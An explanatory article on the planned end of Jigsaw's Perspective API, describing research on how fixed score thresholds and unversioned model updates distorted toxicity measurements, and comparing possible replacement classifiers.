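Perspective API, Jigsaw's free toxicity scorer, has been the standard tool for such measurements since 2017. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Fifty used it to measure online discussion and 61 to evaluate language models. As of early December 2026, the service is still running, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31 as its last day. Jigsaw accepted new access requests only until February and is not helping users move to another tool.

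Many studies counted a text as toxic if its Perspective score was above a fixed value such as 0.7, often without justifying or even reporting that value. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw scaled the score using a dataset that was half toxic, and the score doesn't correspond to the share of readers who would object. Even if 70% of the texts scoring 0.7 in that dataset were toxic, on a forum where only 5% of comments were toxic, about 11% of those scoring 0.7 would be.

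Jigsaw also updated the model without giving researchers citable version numbers. In a 2023 test that Hartmann and colleagues describe, other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts no longer counted as toxic and 232 newly did, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The update also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a widely used toxicity benchmark. Someone who scored one year's comments before an update and the next year's after it could have reported a fall in toxicity that never happened.

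No replacement solves all of these problems. Detoxify is free and researchers can keep a fixed copy, but it was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets and so shares much of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation tool can change without notice, as Perspective did. Language models let researchers write their own definition, but its wording affects the measurement. In one of Yue and Vance's tests, telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic increased the false rise in reply threads.

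Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can compare a new classifier's scores on the same texts. This won't show how the two classifiers compare on a forum outside those datasets. Researchers who have tracked a forum with Perspective for years have until December 31, 2026 to score a recent sample of its comments with both Perspective and its replacement. Otherwise, they won't be able to tell whether a jump in measured toxicity in January 2027 came from the forum or from the new classifier.
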